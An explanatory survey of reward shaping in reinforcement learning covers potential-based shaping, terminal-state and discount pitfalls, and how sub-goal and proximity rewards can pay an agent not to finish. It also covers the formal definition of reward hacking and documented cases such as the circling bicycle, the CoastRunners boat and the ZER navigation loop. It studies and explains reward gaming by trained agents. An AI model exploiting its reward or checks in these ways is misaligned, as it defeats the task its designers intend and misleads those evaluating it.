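Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that moves to an ending from a state with potential 0 receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The first therefore gives more reward whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), although the second has the higher task reward.

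The cup task has the same weakness if collisions also end the episode and the designer applies the formula for Φ to terminal states. If the arm jams the lifted cup against the edge of the shelf, the potential is still 1.2, and the agent keeps all of it. If the arm sets the cup down and lets go, the potential is only 0.2 because the arm is no longer holding the cup, and the success reward brings the total to 1.2 as well. At γ = 0.99, the agent gets a higher return from crashing if the crash comes one step sooner than a successful placement would.

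The remedy is to set Φ to 0 at every ending, whether success, crash or time-out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue. Grześ first suggested setting the last shaping reward to 0, but later showed that this does not work. With that change, the agent no longer gains from the potential of the final state, but it keeps the potential of the state just before, so the problem moves back one step. AtomicRL sets its shaping reward to 0 on the final step, including at time-outs, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. AtomicRL also reduces the weight of the shaping reward during training, which should limit the effect.

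The missing correction at the end of the episode also explains why ReLIC's agent gains reward by walking closer after it is close enough to stop. Its progress term acts like a potential equal to minus the distance to the bowl. If the potential were set to 0 at the end, stopping two metres away would earn an extra 2 and stopping at 1.75 metres would earn an extra 1.75, which would cancel the 0.25 earned by moving closer.

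Time-outs can mislead agents during training even when the designer handles them correctly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and episodes stopped after 250 steps. In one version they lowered the potential by a constant to offset the step penalty, which made it roughly −20 almost everywhere. Every ending, including a time-out, then gave an extra reward of about 20. In some runs the agent found the goal quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had happened to time out. Reaching the goal was still the best policy, and the stuck agents should have learned it with unlimited training, but they did not learn it in the time they had.

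### Why the discount belongs in the formula

It seems natural to reward plain progress, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), without multiplying the first term by γ. If γ is 1, there is no difference. If γ is below 1, the potentials along the path no longer cancel completely. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, work out what is left over in an episode that never ends:

total = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)·(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

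The second part gives the agent a small reward for every step it spends in a high-potential state, so a plain progress reward becomes a proximity reward again.

The effect is small per step but can be enough to delay the finish. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0 at the end, the arm with the cup beside the shelf receives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 if it places the cup now. Under plain progress, waiting one step gives a reward of 0, and placing the cup afterwards is worth 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.198. Waiting is slightly better, and remains so until the last moment before the time-out. With γ in the formula, the waiting step gives a reward of −0.012, so waiting and then placing the cup is worth −0.21. The agent loses 0.01 by waiting, exactly what it would lose under the success reward alone.

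Tan and colleagues tested the two approaches on three real-robot tasks. Their agent succeeded in 85.0% of attempts with potential-based shaping and in 41.3% without it. They report that the agent without it reached states that were good enough and stayed there, as the formula predicts. The gap is surprisingly large for such a small reward per step, and other effects may have contributed to it. Their proof assumes that episodes never end, so when a robot's attempts do end, the guarantee still depends on setting the final potential to 0.

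Designers still use both forms. *Event2Reward* (2026), which learns to estimate a robot's progress, includes the discount and sets the potential to 0 in terminal states. *Grana* (2026) rewards short sequences of recorded robot actions with plain differences in estimated progress and applies the discount only when adding up those differences. That may work well in practice, but the 1999 theorem does not cover it.

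### Potentials as initial guesses

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get the same effect without any shaping reward by changing the initial Q-values. A learner that keeps a table of Q-values starts with a number in each entry, often 0. Adding Φ(s) to these numbers leads to exactly the same learning as adding potential-based rewards.

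To see why, suppose two learners grasp the cup for the first time, moving from a potential of 0.2 to one of 0.5, with γ = 1 and no task reward. The first learner's table contains only zeros, but it receives a shaping reward of 0.3, so its estimate for grasping was 0.3 too low. The second learner receives no shaping reward, but its table starts with 0.2 for the old state and 0.5 for the new one, so its estimate was also 0.3 too low. Both learners make the same correction on this step and every later one, so their tables always differ by Φ(s).

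That difference does not affect behaviour as long as the learner chooses actions by comparing their Q-values within a state. Most common methods do this, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value and taking it except for occasional random choices. For a small table of Q-values, the simplest method is therefore to use the potential as the initial values and leave the reward unchanged. With a neural network, setting the initial value of every state is difficult, so shaping rewards remain a practical way to supply the same information.

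The equivalence also implies that a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem just to find the goal, whereas high initial values make it try everything systematically. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which learning speed depended on how optimistic the initial values were compared with the potential.

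Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this with the ideal potential, Φ = V*, on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent soon found a good route when its initial Q-values were 0, but when they were 1 or −1, it had not settled on one after 100,000 training steps. If untried actions start at 1, the agent has to try them all before it can identify a good one. If they start at −1, the first mediocre action it tries gets a higher value than any untried one, so the agent keeps repeating it.

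Their analysis also reveals a flaw in the cup potential. The final step, putting the cup on the shelf, earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This is still the best option in the long run, since a time-out earns −1.2. But a learner whose initial values are all 0 gets a negative reward the first time it succeeds, so it will prefer actions it hasn't tried. The potential just before success has to stay below the success reward to avoid this. Halving all the weights would lower that potential to 0.6, and the final step would then earn 0.4.

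Small steps cause a similar problem. Suppose the arm takes 50 steps to carry the lifted cup to the shelf, raising the potential from 1.0 to 1.2. Each step adds 0.004, but at γ = 0.99 discounting subtracts more than 0.01, so every step in the right direction earns a small negative reward. Standing still or moving away earns even less, so the ranking is correct, but the learner has to try those actions too to find that out. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some changes a reward with the wrong sign. A potential that grows exponentially reduces the problem. Shifting the potential by a constant also helps, but it can cause the time-out problem described above.

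### Potentials that change and bonuses that depend on history

The original proof assumes that Φ stays the same throughout training. Many designers now use a learned model to estimate progress, and its estimates may change as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the agent uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there:

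F = γ·Φ(next state, time of arrival) − Φ(current state, time of arrival)

The potentials along the path then cancel as before. The equivalence with initial values no longer holds, because a table filled in at the start cannot reflect later changes.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps, using potentials that carried no useful information. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential tended to be higher far from the goal. They repeated the experiment 100 times, training the agents for 1,000 episodes each time. All the agents learned the 41-step route, even though the shaping rewards kept changing. Those with random potentials took longer to learn it than those without shaping.

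Some bonuses depend on the agent's whole history, not just its current state. Intrinsic motivation, a family of rewards for exploring, is the main example. An agent might receive a bonus of 1 for its first visit to a square, 1/2 for its second and 1/3 for its third. Such bonuses can help an agent find a distant goal, but they can also make it worthwhile to wander before going there.

In 2024, Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to these bonuses. Their basic method gives the bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts them all, adjusting for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 on the first step of a 200-step episode requires subtracting about 3.7 on the last. The proof covers any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, which includes most rewards for exploration.

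The method gives the agent a bonus and later takes it back. This works because the agent is slow to connect the deduction with actions it took hundreds of steps earlier. Such difficulty with credit assignment usually hinders learning, but here it lets the bonus guide exploration until the agent learns that the bonus is worth nothing overall. Forbes and colleagues also tried taking back each bonus after a fixed number of steps, and subtracting the average bonus from each one so that the final deduction would be smaller.

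They tested these variants on a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The results for their largest bonus, with γ = 0.995, were:

| Exploration bonus | Training steps before the agent settled | Average steps to finish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never settled | 635 |
| Paid and kept | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Repaid at the end | Never settled | 635 |
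| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.9 million | 36 |

The agent that kept its bonuses learned to reach the goal but, as expected, it wandered, taking about 26 more steps than the best agent. The agent that gave back all its bonuses at the end, without subtracting the average, did not learn the task in 10 million steps, although its best policy was the right one in theory. Forbes and colleagues had warned that large deductions could teach an agent that the final part of an episode, where it reaches the goal, is bad.

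Repayment did not show the same advantage on a much harder problem. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested several safe methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to find them. None of the earlier methods, including both kinds of repayment, did better than letting the agent keep the bonus. A new method did better than keeping the bonus. It estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best.

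### Preserving the wrong goal

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the task's own reward, which may not be the true reward. If the success reward for the cup does not penalize broken plates, the best policy may break plates, and adding a potential will not change that. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that potential-based shaping cannot give the agent a reason to prefer the goal over other endings if the original reward does not.

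In Robo-Dopamine, the learned model that supplies the potential also determines when the robot receives the success reward, so a person does not have to check whether the robot has finished. The reward is 1 when the model's progress estimate is at least 0.95. In a separate test on 180 recorded robot attempts, the model classified 92.8% of the outcomes correctly. If the robot finds a position that the model misclassifies as success, it receives the full success reward there. Potential-based shaping then preserves the robot's preference for that position, just as it would preserve a preference for finishing the task.

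## How combined rewards can pay an agent not to finish

Many designers add sub-goal and proximity rewards without the corrections that would make them potential-based. An agent may then earn more by leaving the task unfinished than by finishing it. A designer can check for this before training by comparing the reward for finishing with what the agent could collect in the rest of the episode if it didn't finish.

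In the cup task, the arm has 200 steps and receives a reward of 1 for success, 0.5 each for grasping and lifting the cup, and up to 0.2 per step for closeness. Success ends the episode. The calculations here use γ = 1 unless otherwise stated.

### Hovering near the goal

Suppose the arm takes 20 steps to bring its hand near the cup, where the closeness score is 0.8 and the proximity reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per step. If the arm then grasps, lifts and places the cup by step 40, those 20 steps earn 1 for success, 1 for the two bonuses and at most 4 in proximity rewards, for a total of at most 6. If the hand instead stays where it is for the remaining 180 steps, it earns 28.8, almost five times as much.

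The arm can do even better by grasping the cup, lifting it and holding it near the shelf, because it then gets both bonuses as well. By placing the cup it would gain the success reward but give up the proximity reward on every step that was left. Finishing therefore beats holding only if

S > u·(T − t)

where S is the success reward, u is the reward per step for waiting, T is the length of the episode and t is the step on which the arm could finish. At step 40 the right-hand side is 0.16 × 160 = 25.6, but the success reward is only 1. Placing the cup doesn't beat holding it to the end until step 194, when six steps remain.

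If the arm can observe the time, its best policy is to hold the cup until step 200 and place it then. That arm would pass any test that records only whether it finished, although it takes five times as long as necessary. An arm that can't observe the time can't do this. If it has any fixed chance of placing the cup on each step, it loses more reward on average than it gains, so its best policy is never to place the cup.

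Discounting reduces the problem but does not remove it. At γ = 0.99, 160 steps of waiting are worth 12.8 instead of 25.6, still far more than 1.

One way to satisfy the inequality is to raise S. For example, the robot-arm reward gives 150 for success and at most 0.5 for any other step, so success outweighs up to 300 steps of waiting. Another way is to let the episode continue after success and give the full 0.2 on every step while the cup stands on the shelf, so the agent gets the most reward by placing it early.

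Another option is to subtract 0.2 from every proximity reward, so that hovering gives -0.04 per step instead of 0.16. This gives the arm a reason to end the episode soon, even without succeeding. An arm that stays far from the cup for 200 steps receives a total reward of -40, so if collisions also end the episode, an arm that rarely succeeds may do best by crashing immediately.

### Repeating a sub-goal

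If the grasping bonus is given every time the hand closes on the cup, the arm can keep earning it by grasping and releasing the cup over and over. Suppose the hand starts at the cup and each round takes four steps. In 200 steps the arm can complete 50 rounds and earn 0.5 × 50 = 25. The same inequality applies, with u equal to the reward for one round divided by the number of steps in the round, here 0.5/4 = 0.125 per step.

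An agent can also combine these loopholes. If the hand is open beside the cup for two of the four steps, it collects another 0.32 in proximity rewards, bringing the total for each round to 0.82. Suppose the designer has checked only for hovering and raised the success reward to 26. From step 20 onwards, an arm that finishes at step 40 earns at most 31, while one that keeps grasping and releasing completes 45 rounds and earns 36.9. A designer therefore has to find the loop that earns the most.

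### Rewarding approach without penalising retreat

An agent can collect a progress reward repeatedly if the reward is positive when the hand approaches the cup and zero when it retreats. Suppose the reward is 0.2 times any increase in the closeness score. With its hand at the cup, the agent can back off without penalty until the score falls from 1 to 0.5, then earn 0.1 by returning. If each round trip takes four steps, the agent can make 40 trips in 160 steps and earn 4.

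A moving agent can do the same by circling. It earns a reward during the part of each lap when it gets closer to the goal, and it isn't penalised for moving away again. This works on any loop except a circle centred on the goal, where the agent earns nothing because its distance never changes.

A penalty for retreating that equals the reward for approaching closes this loophole, and a smaller penalty may be enough in a short episode. If the penalty is 90% of the reward, each trip earns a net 0.01. With 160 steps left, the agent can make 40 trips and earn 0.4, which is less than the success reward. With 1,000 steps left, the trips would earn 2.5, and the agent would again do better by not finishing.

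The table gives the smallest success reward that would make it worthwhile to finish at step 40 instead of continuing each loop for 160 steps:

| What the arm repeats | Reward per round | Steps per round | Success reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the cup near the shelf | 0.16 | 1 | 25.6 |
| Grasping and releasing, bonus for every grasp | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| The same, with proximity rewards | 0.82 | 4 | 32.8 |
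| Holding the cup, bonus on every step | 0.5 | 1 | 80 |
| Backing off halfway and returning, no penalty | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

### Bonuses that the agent can earn only once

Giving each bonus at most once per episode stops the agent from accumulating it by repetition. But Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

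Suppose the designer adds a third bonus of 0.5 for turning the cup's handle forward, but turning it leaves the arm no time to reach the shelf. Ignoring proximity rewards, an arm that grasps, lifts and turns the cup earns 1.5. An arm that skips the turn and tries to place the cup earns 1 from the first two bonuses, plus the success reward of 1 with probability p, for an average of 1 + p. Trying to finish therefore gives a higher average return only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.4, the rewards favor turning the cup, which never completes the task, over an attempt that would complete it 40% of the time.

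In general, trying to finish is worthwhile for the agent only if the chance of success exceeds the value of the forgone bonuses divided by the success reward. In this example, a success reward of 10 would lower that threshold to 0.05. For ERA, Chen and colleagues advise making the success reward larger than everything else the agent could accumulate. This ensures that a guaranteed success is worth more than any unfinished attempt, but an uncertain success may still be worth less on average.

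The problem can arise even when every sub-goal is necessary for success. In Dou and colleagues' mining task, the eight sub-goals are together worth 4 and success is worth 1, assuming the agent receives each reward once. An agent that completes all eight sub-goals but is too slow to mine the iron gets 4. An agent that hurries, and finishes 60% of the time but otherwise dies before completing any sub-goal, averages 0.6 × 5 = 3. The slow agent gets the higher return although it never finishes.

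The chance of success also depends on how much the agent has practised. An untrained arm might place the cup in 5% of attempts and a trained one in 95%. Early in training, turning the cup therefore earns more reward on average. If the arm settles on turning the cup, it stops practising the placement, which would eventually have earned more. So one-time bonuses can keep an agent from finishing even when the best policy under the combined reward does finish.

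### DSADF's proximity formula

The same analysis applies to DSADF's proximity term, which rewards an action when a description of its effect resembles the current sub-goal. Like a bonus for every grasp, the term keeps no record of earlier rewards and does not cancel an action's reward when the agent undoes the action. The reward stays because the formula does not subtract the previous step's similarity.

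With a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2, a matching action earns 0.16. Seven matching actions earn 1.12, more than the success reward, and a 10,000-step training rollout could in principle earn 1,600. Even with discounting at γ = 0.99, an endless series of matching actions would be worth 16.

The amount of this reward the agent could collect depends on whether training moves on to the next sub-goal when the agent completes one. Dou and colleagues don't specify this. If training doesn't move on, matching actions keep earning rewards after completion. If it does, the agent could still gain by delaying completion, but only through actions that resemble the sub-goal without achieving it.

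If a training rollout continues after success, the agent can still earn proximity rewards, so it loses nothing by finishing. However, the success reward may be a small part of its total return.

These are weaknesses of the formula as printed, but Dou and colleagues report no reward gaming, and their agent usually finished its tasks.

### When two rewards disagree about policies

In each of these examples, the success reward and the combined reward rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this the basis of a formal definition. Write J(A) for the expected return of policy A. A true reward and a proxy reward are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

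J_true(A) < J_true(B) and J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B)

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return. The cup rewards are hackable because hovering has a higher proxy return than placing the cup but a lower true return.

Under this definition, whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on which policies the agent could adopt. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

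The proxy is safe when the robot's choices are fixed, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy has the higher proxy return, 1 compared with 0.9, but the lower true return, 1 compared with 1.9.

The main theorem shows that if the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues call the first kind equivalent and the second trivial. A proxy that simplifies the true reward by ignoring only some of the differences between policies is therefore hackable.

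The proof uses visit counts, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which the return increases. If the true and proxy rewards have different directions, some small move increases one return and reduces the other. The set of all policies contains a pair that differs by such a move, so one policy has the higher true return and the other has the higher proxy return.

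Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only good policies, even though training should discard the others. The set of policies whose return is within a small margin of the best still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of policies, a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward increases, decreases or stays constant along that line, so a proxy must be equivalent to the true reward, opposed to it or trivial. Even when the result holds, it shows only that some unhackable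 proxy exists, not that a particular set of sub-goal bonuses is one.

Potential-based shaping is compatible with the theorem because it leaves the whole ranking of policies as it was, and so produces an equivalent reward.

Unhackability is a stricter requirement than keeping the best policy unchanged. Suppose the arm can always place the cup, and the only reward added to the success reward is a one-time bonus of 0.5 for grasping. The best policy still finishes, with a return of 1.5. But a policy that always grasps the cup and never places it has a proxy return of 0.5. That is higher than the 0.45 for a policy that completes the task in 30% of episodes and does nothing in the rest, so the rewards are hackable. Training could pass through a policy that never succeeds on its way to the best one, or stop there.

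Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement, however small and however unlikely the policies involved, and they stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for sub-goal and proximity rewards, but it doesn't show how often they fail. Laidlaw and colleagues use a more lenient definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), under which hacking occurs only if the proxy's best policy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. The grasping bonus does not meet this definition, since its best policy finishes every time. The original cup reward, for an arm that can't observe the time, does meet it when compared with any reference policy that sometimes succeeds.

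### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Sutton and Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for sub-goals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) found in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a very small sub-goal reward can do serious damage in some environments.

Their analysis distinguishes the reward of a state, which measures how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards it leads to. A cup in the hand has value because the arm can then put it on the shelf. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from changes of scale and the addition of a constant, it has the form

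proxy = (1 − β)·reward + β·value

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

The model has three states. In the common state, an agent that tries to move reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε on each step. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number M at the terminal goal. There are no episodes, and the agent maximises its average reward per step.

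For example, let M = 20, ε = 1/30 and β = 0.1:

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 17.8 | 0.88 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.4 | 19.9 |

An agent that always moves spends an average of 30 steps per round in the common state and one at each goal. Its true reward is 19 per round of 32 steps, or 0.59 per step, and its proxy reward is 0.65 per step. If it stays at the instrumental goal instead, its proxy reward rises to 0.88 per step, but its true reward falls to −1, the lowest possible average. The proxy reward for the instrumental goal is less than a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal, but it is enough to make the agent stay.

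Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough. They attribute it to two properties of the environment. The agent can't return often to the state with the high reward, and it can stay in or keep returning to a state that has a high value but low reward of its own.

Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards that a program learns from people's choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person comparing two short recordings, neither of which reaches the treasure, will probably choose the one in which the robot gets closer. A common learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each recording, so it infers that getting closer is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues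 prove that with one-step recordings and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In their model with ε = 1/30, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.04.

### How well the model fits sub-goal bonuses

Marklund and colleagues note that hand-written rewards may conflate means and ends too, but do not analyse these rewards in detail. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real environments.

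Limiting bonuses to mixtures of reward and value is too restrictive for the cup task. If the arm can always place the cup in time and γ = 1, every state before success has the same value under the success reward, because each leads to a reward of 1. No such mixture could then give a bonus specifically for grasping.

Fortunately, a lemma in the proof does not require an exact mixture. If the proxy reward in the common state is 0 and the reward at the instrumental goal is positive, the lemma implies that the agent stays there whenever

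terminal reward < instrumental reward × (1 + 1/ε)

The factor in brackets is the average number of steps that the agent spends away from the instrumental goal when it moves on. The inequality has the same form as the hovering inequality, but it counts the steps until the agent returns to the instrumental goal instead of the steps cut off by success. If the arm receives 0.5 on every step while it holds the cup, and would lose 160 such steps by finishing, the success reward has to exceed 80. In one respect, the cup task is even less favourable to finishing, because success ends the episode and the agent can't return to the sub-goal.

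The model also applies to bonuses given for every grasp, since the arm can earn them again by releasing the cup and regrasping it. It doesn't apply to one-time bonuses, because once the arm has received its 0.5 for grasping, it earns nothing more by holding the cup. One-time bonuses can still mislead an agent that has to choose between routes, but the theorem about staying at the instrumental goal does not cover that case.

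The two kinds of reward also respond differently to a larger success reward. In the theorem, raising M also raises the value of the instrumental goal, and with it the proxy reward there, so a designer can't solve the problem by making success more valuable. A hand-written bonus of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so in an episode of fixed length, a large enough success reward will make finishing worthwhile. However, it can't help an agent that never finishes by chance and so never receives it.

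The same values do no harm when used as a potential. In the three-state example, the agent would then receive 17.8 for moving from the common state to the instrumental goal, 1.6 for reaching the terminal goal, and −19.4 for returning to the common state. With these shaping rewards added to the true reward, the agent still averages 0.59 per step by moving and −1 by staying.

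## Reported cases of agents exploiting intermediate rewards

Agents have exploited several of these loopholes in real training runs. The best-known case involves a simulated bicycle from 1998. The best-measured case involves a navigation reward that at least three published systems had used before anyone reported a flaw in it.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. According to a passage Klassen quotes from the paper, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

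Some retellings put the circles around the goal. That is unlikely, since a circle centred on the goal earns nothing under this reward.

If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, circling earns more reward than riding straight to the goal only in the long run. On a circle around the start, the bicycle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal in one half of each lap and loses that distance again, without penalty, in the other half. Riding straight to the goal gains 1,000 metres, but only once. Without discounting, circling therefore earns more after 10 to 25 laps, or a little over three kilometres of riding whatever the radius. Until the bicycle reaches the goal, riding straight earns about three times as much per metre, so the missing penalty may not fully explain the circling. A steady turn may also have been easier to balance than a straight line.

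Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. Klassen illustrates the standard repair with a simplified version of the problem, in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and with no time limit it can earn more this way than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the same round trip loses 2.

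### Touching the ball and hitting the targets

In their 1999 paper on potential-based shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell report a similar case from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a soccer-playing robot. Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. A bonus for every grasp of the cup can be exploited in the same way. The account is second-hand and omits the size of the reward and any fix, so it is weaker evidence than the other cases. A potential-based version would have subtracted the reward whenever the robot lost contact with the ball.

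OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-documented case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the game's score as the reward, assuming the score would reflect how well the boat raced.

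The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI adds that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

The targets work like sub-goal bonuses that the agent can earn repeatedly, and the score apparently includes no separate success reward. The amounts were chosen by the game's makers, not OpenAI. They designed the scoring for human players, who generally want to finish the race anyway, so it could be a good enough measure for them but a bad reward for an agent that has no other reason to finish.

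OpenAI does not report a fix. It suggests having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its attempts, or training it on many games so that it can infer what a racing game usually rewards. It also warns that the last approach could teach the wrong lesson, since an agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it is dangerous.

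### An arm that would not stack its brick

The boat kept collecting a reward it had already found. A robot arm can also get stuck because the reward drops just before the task is finished. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. In the final version of the reward, the arm received these amounts on every step:

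| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, depending on distance |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Holding the first brick and moving it towards the second | 0.25 to 0.5, depending on distance |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

An attempt continues after the arm stacks the bricks, so the arm earns the most reward by stacking them early. Popov and colleagues report that their trained arm succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

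The researchers ran into three failures while designing the reward. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. This is a common weakness of sub-goal rewards, which treat every grasp as equally good even if only some are useful for the next step.

In another case, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The final grasping reward requires the brick to be 3 cm above the table. If this case used a similar rule, the reward would presumably have stopped as the arm lowered the brick into place.

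A gap like this can keep an arm from finishing even when finishing is the best policy. Suppose 50 steps remain, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, and trying to stack it takes five unrewarded steps. Holding the brick to the end earns 12.5, while a successful attempt earns 45. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying earns more on average only if the arm succeeds more than 28% of the time. If holding the brick earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 56%. A skilled arm would easily pass either threshold, but one that is still learning would not. These figures use the reward amounts from the final version because Popov and colleagues don't give the amounts in the faulty versions.

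In the third failure, the arm flipped the brick over because the designers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Flipping presumably raised that point without the arm having to lift the brick. Retellings often specify that the reward measured the height of the brick's underside, but the paper mentions only a wrong reference point. The designers measured the sub-goal incorrectly, though the amounts and timing of the rewards may have been fine.

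Popov and colleagues state that the brick can reach the 3 cm height used in the final reward only if the arm is holding it, which would rule out flipping, but they do not describe a separate fix for each failure. They also avoided intermediate rewards altogether by starting practice attempts at random points along the runs of an already trained controller, so that some attempts began close to success. The arm then learned the whole task from the success reward alone in a million steps. However, this method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

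### A reward that stopped at the edge of the goal area

In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph from somewhere in an unfamiliar house and has to find where it was taken. The usual reward, like ReLIC's, is for getting closer to that spot. Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) point out in *Zero Experience Required* that this reward doesn't depend on what the agent is looking at. If the photograph shows an oven, the agent can stop beside the oven while looking at a book on the counter and still receive the full success reward.

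They therefore added a reward for turning towards the view in the photograph. Later researchers call the combination the ZER reward:

R = (previous distance − current distance) + (previous angle − current angle, if within 1 metre of the goal) − 0.01

Distance is measured in metres along the shortest walkable path, and the angle is the difference, in radians, between the agent's view and the view in the photograph. The agent earns 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal and another 5 if it is facing within 25 degrees of the right direction. An attempt can last up to 1,000 steps. On each step, the agent moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees or stops.

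Al-Halah and colleagues did not report any exploitation. Replacing the usual reward with the new one raised their agent's success rate from 22.6% to 24.4%, but its path efficiency (SPL) fell slightly, from 18.0% to 17.3%. SPL gives a success full credit if the agent took the shortest route and less credit for longer routes. The agent reached 29.2% success when Al-Halah and colleagues also varied the direction of the photographs during training.

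*OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a much stronger agent trained on the same reward learned not to finish. It entered the goal area, turned towards the goal, left the area, turned back and repeated the process. The agent earns a reward for turning the right way inside the area and would lose it by turning back there. It avoided this loss by leaving the area first, since there is no penalty for turning back outside it.

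The simplest version of the loop takes 14 steps. The agent starts just inside the area, facing away from the photographed view. The table shows what it earns for changes in angle under the ZER reward and under the repaired version:

| Movement | Steps | ZER reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning around inside the area | 6 | +3.14 | +3.14 |
| Stepping out | 1 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Turning around outside | 6 | 0 | 0 |
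| Stepping back in, facing away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole loop | 14 | +3.14 | 0 |

In each loop, the rewards for distance cancel out and the penalties for the 14 steps total 0.14, so the agent earns a net 3.00 under the ZER reward. Four loops give it more than the success reward of 10. In 1,000 steps, it could complete 71 loops and earn about 213.

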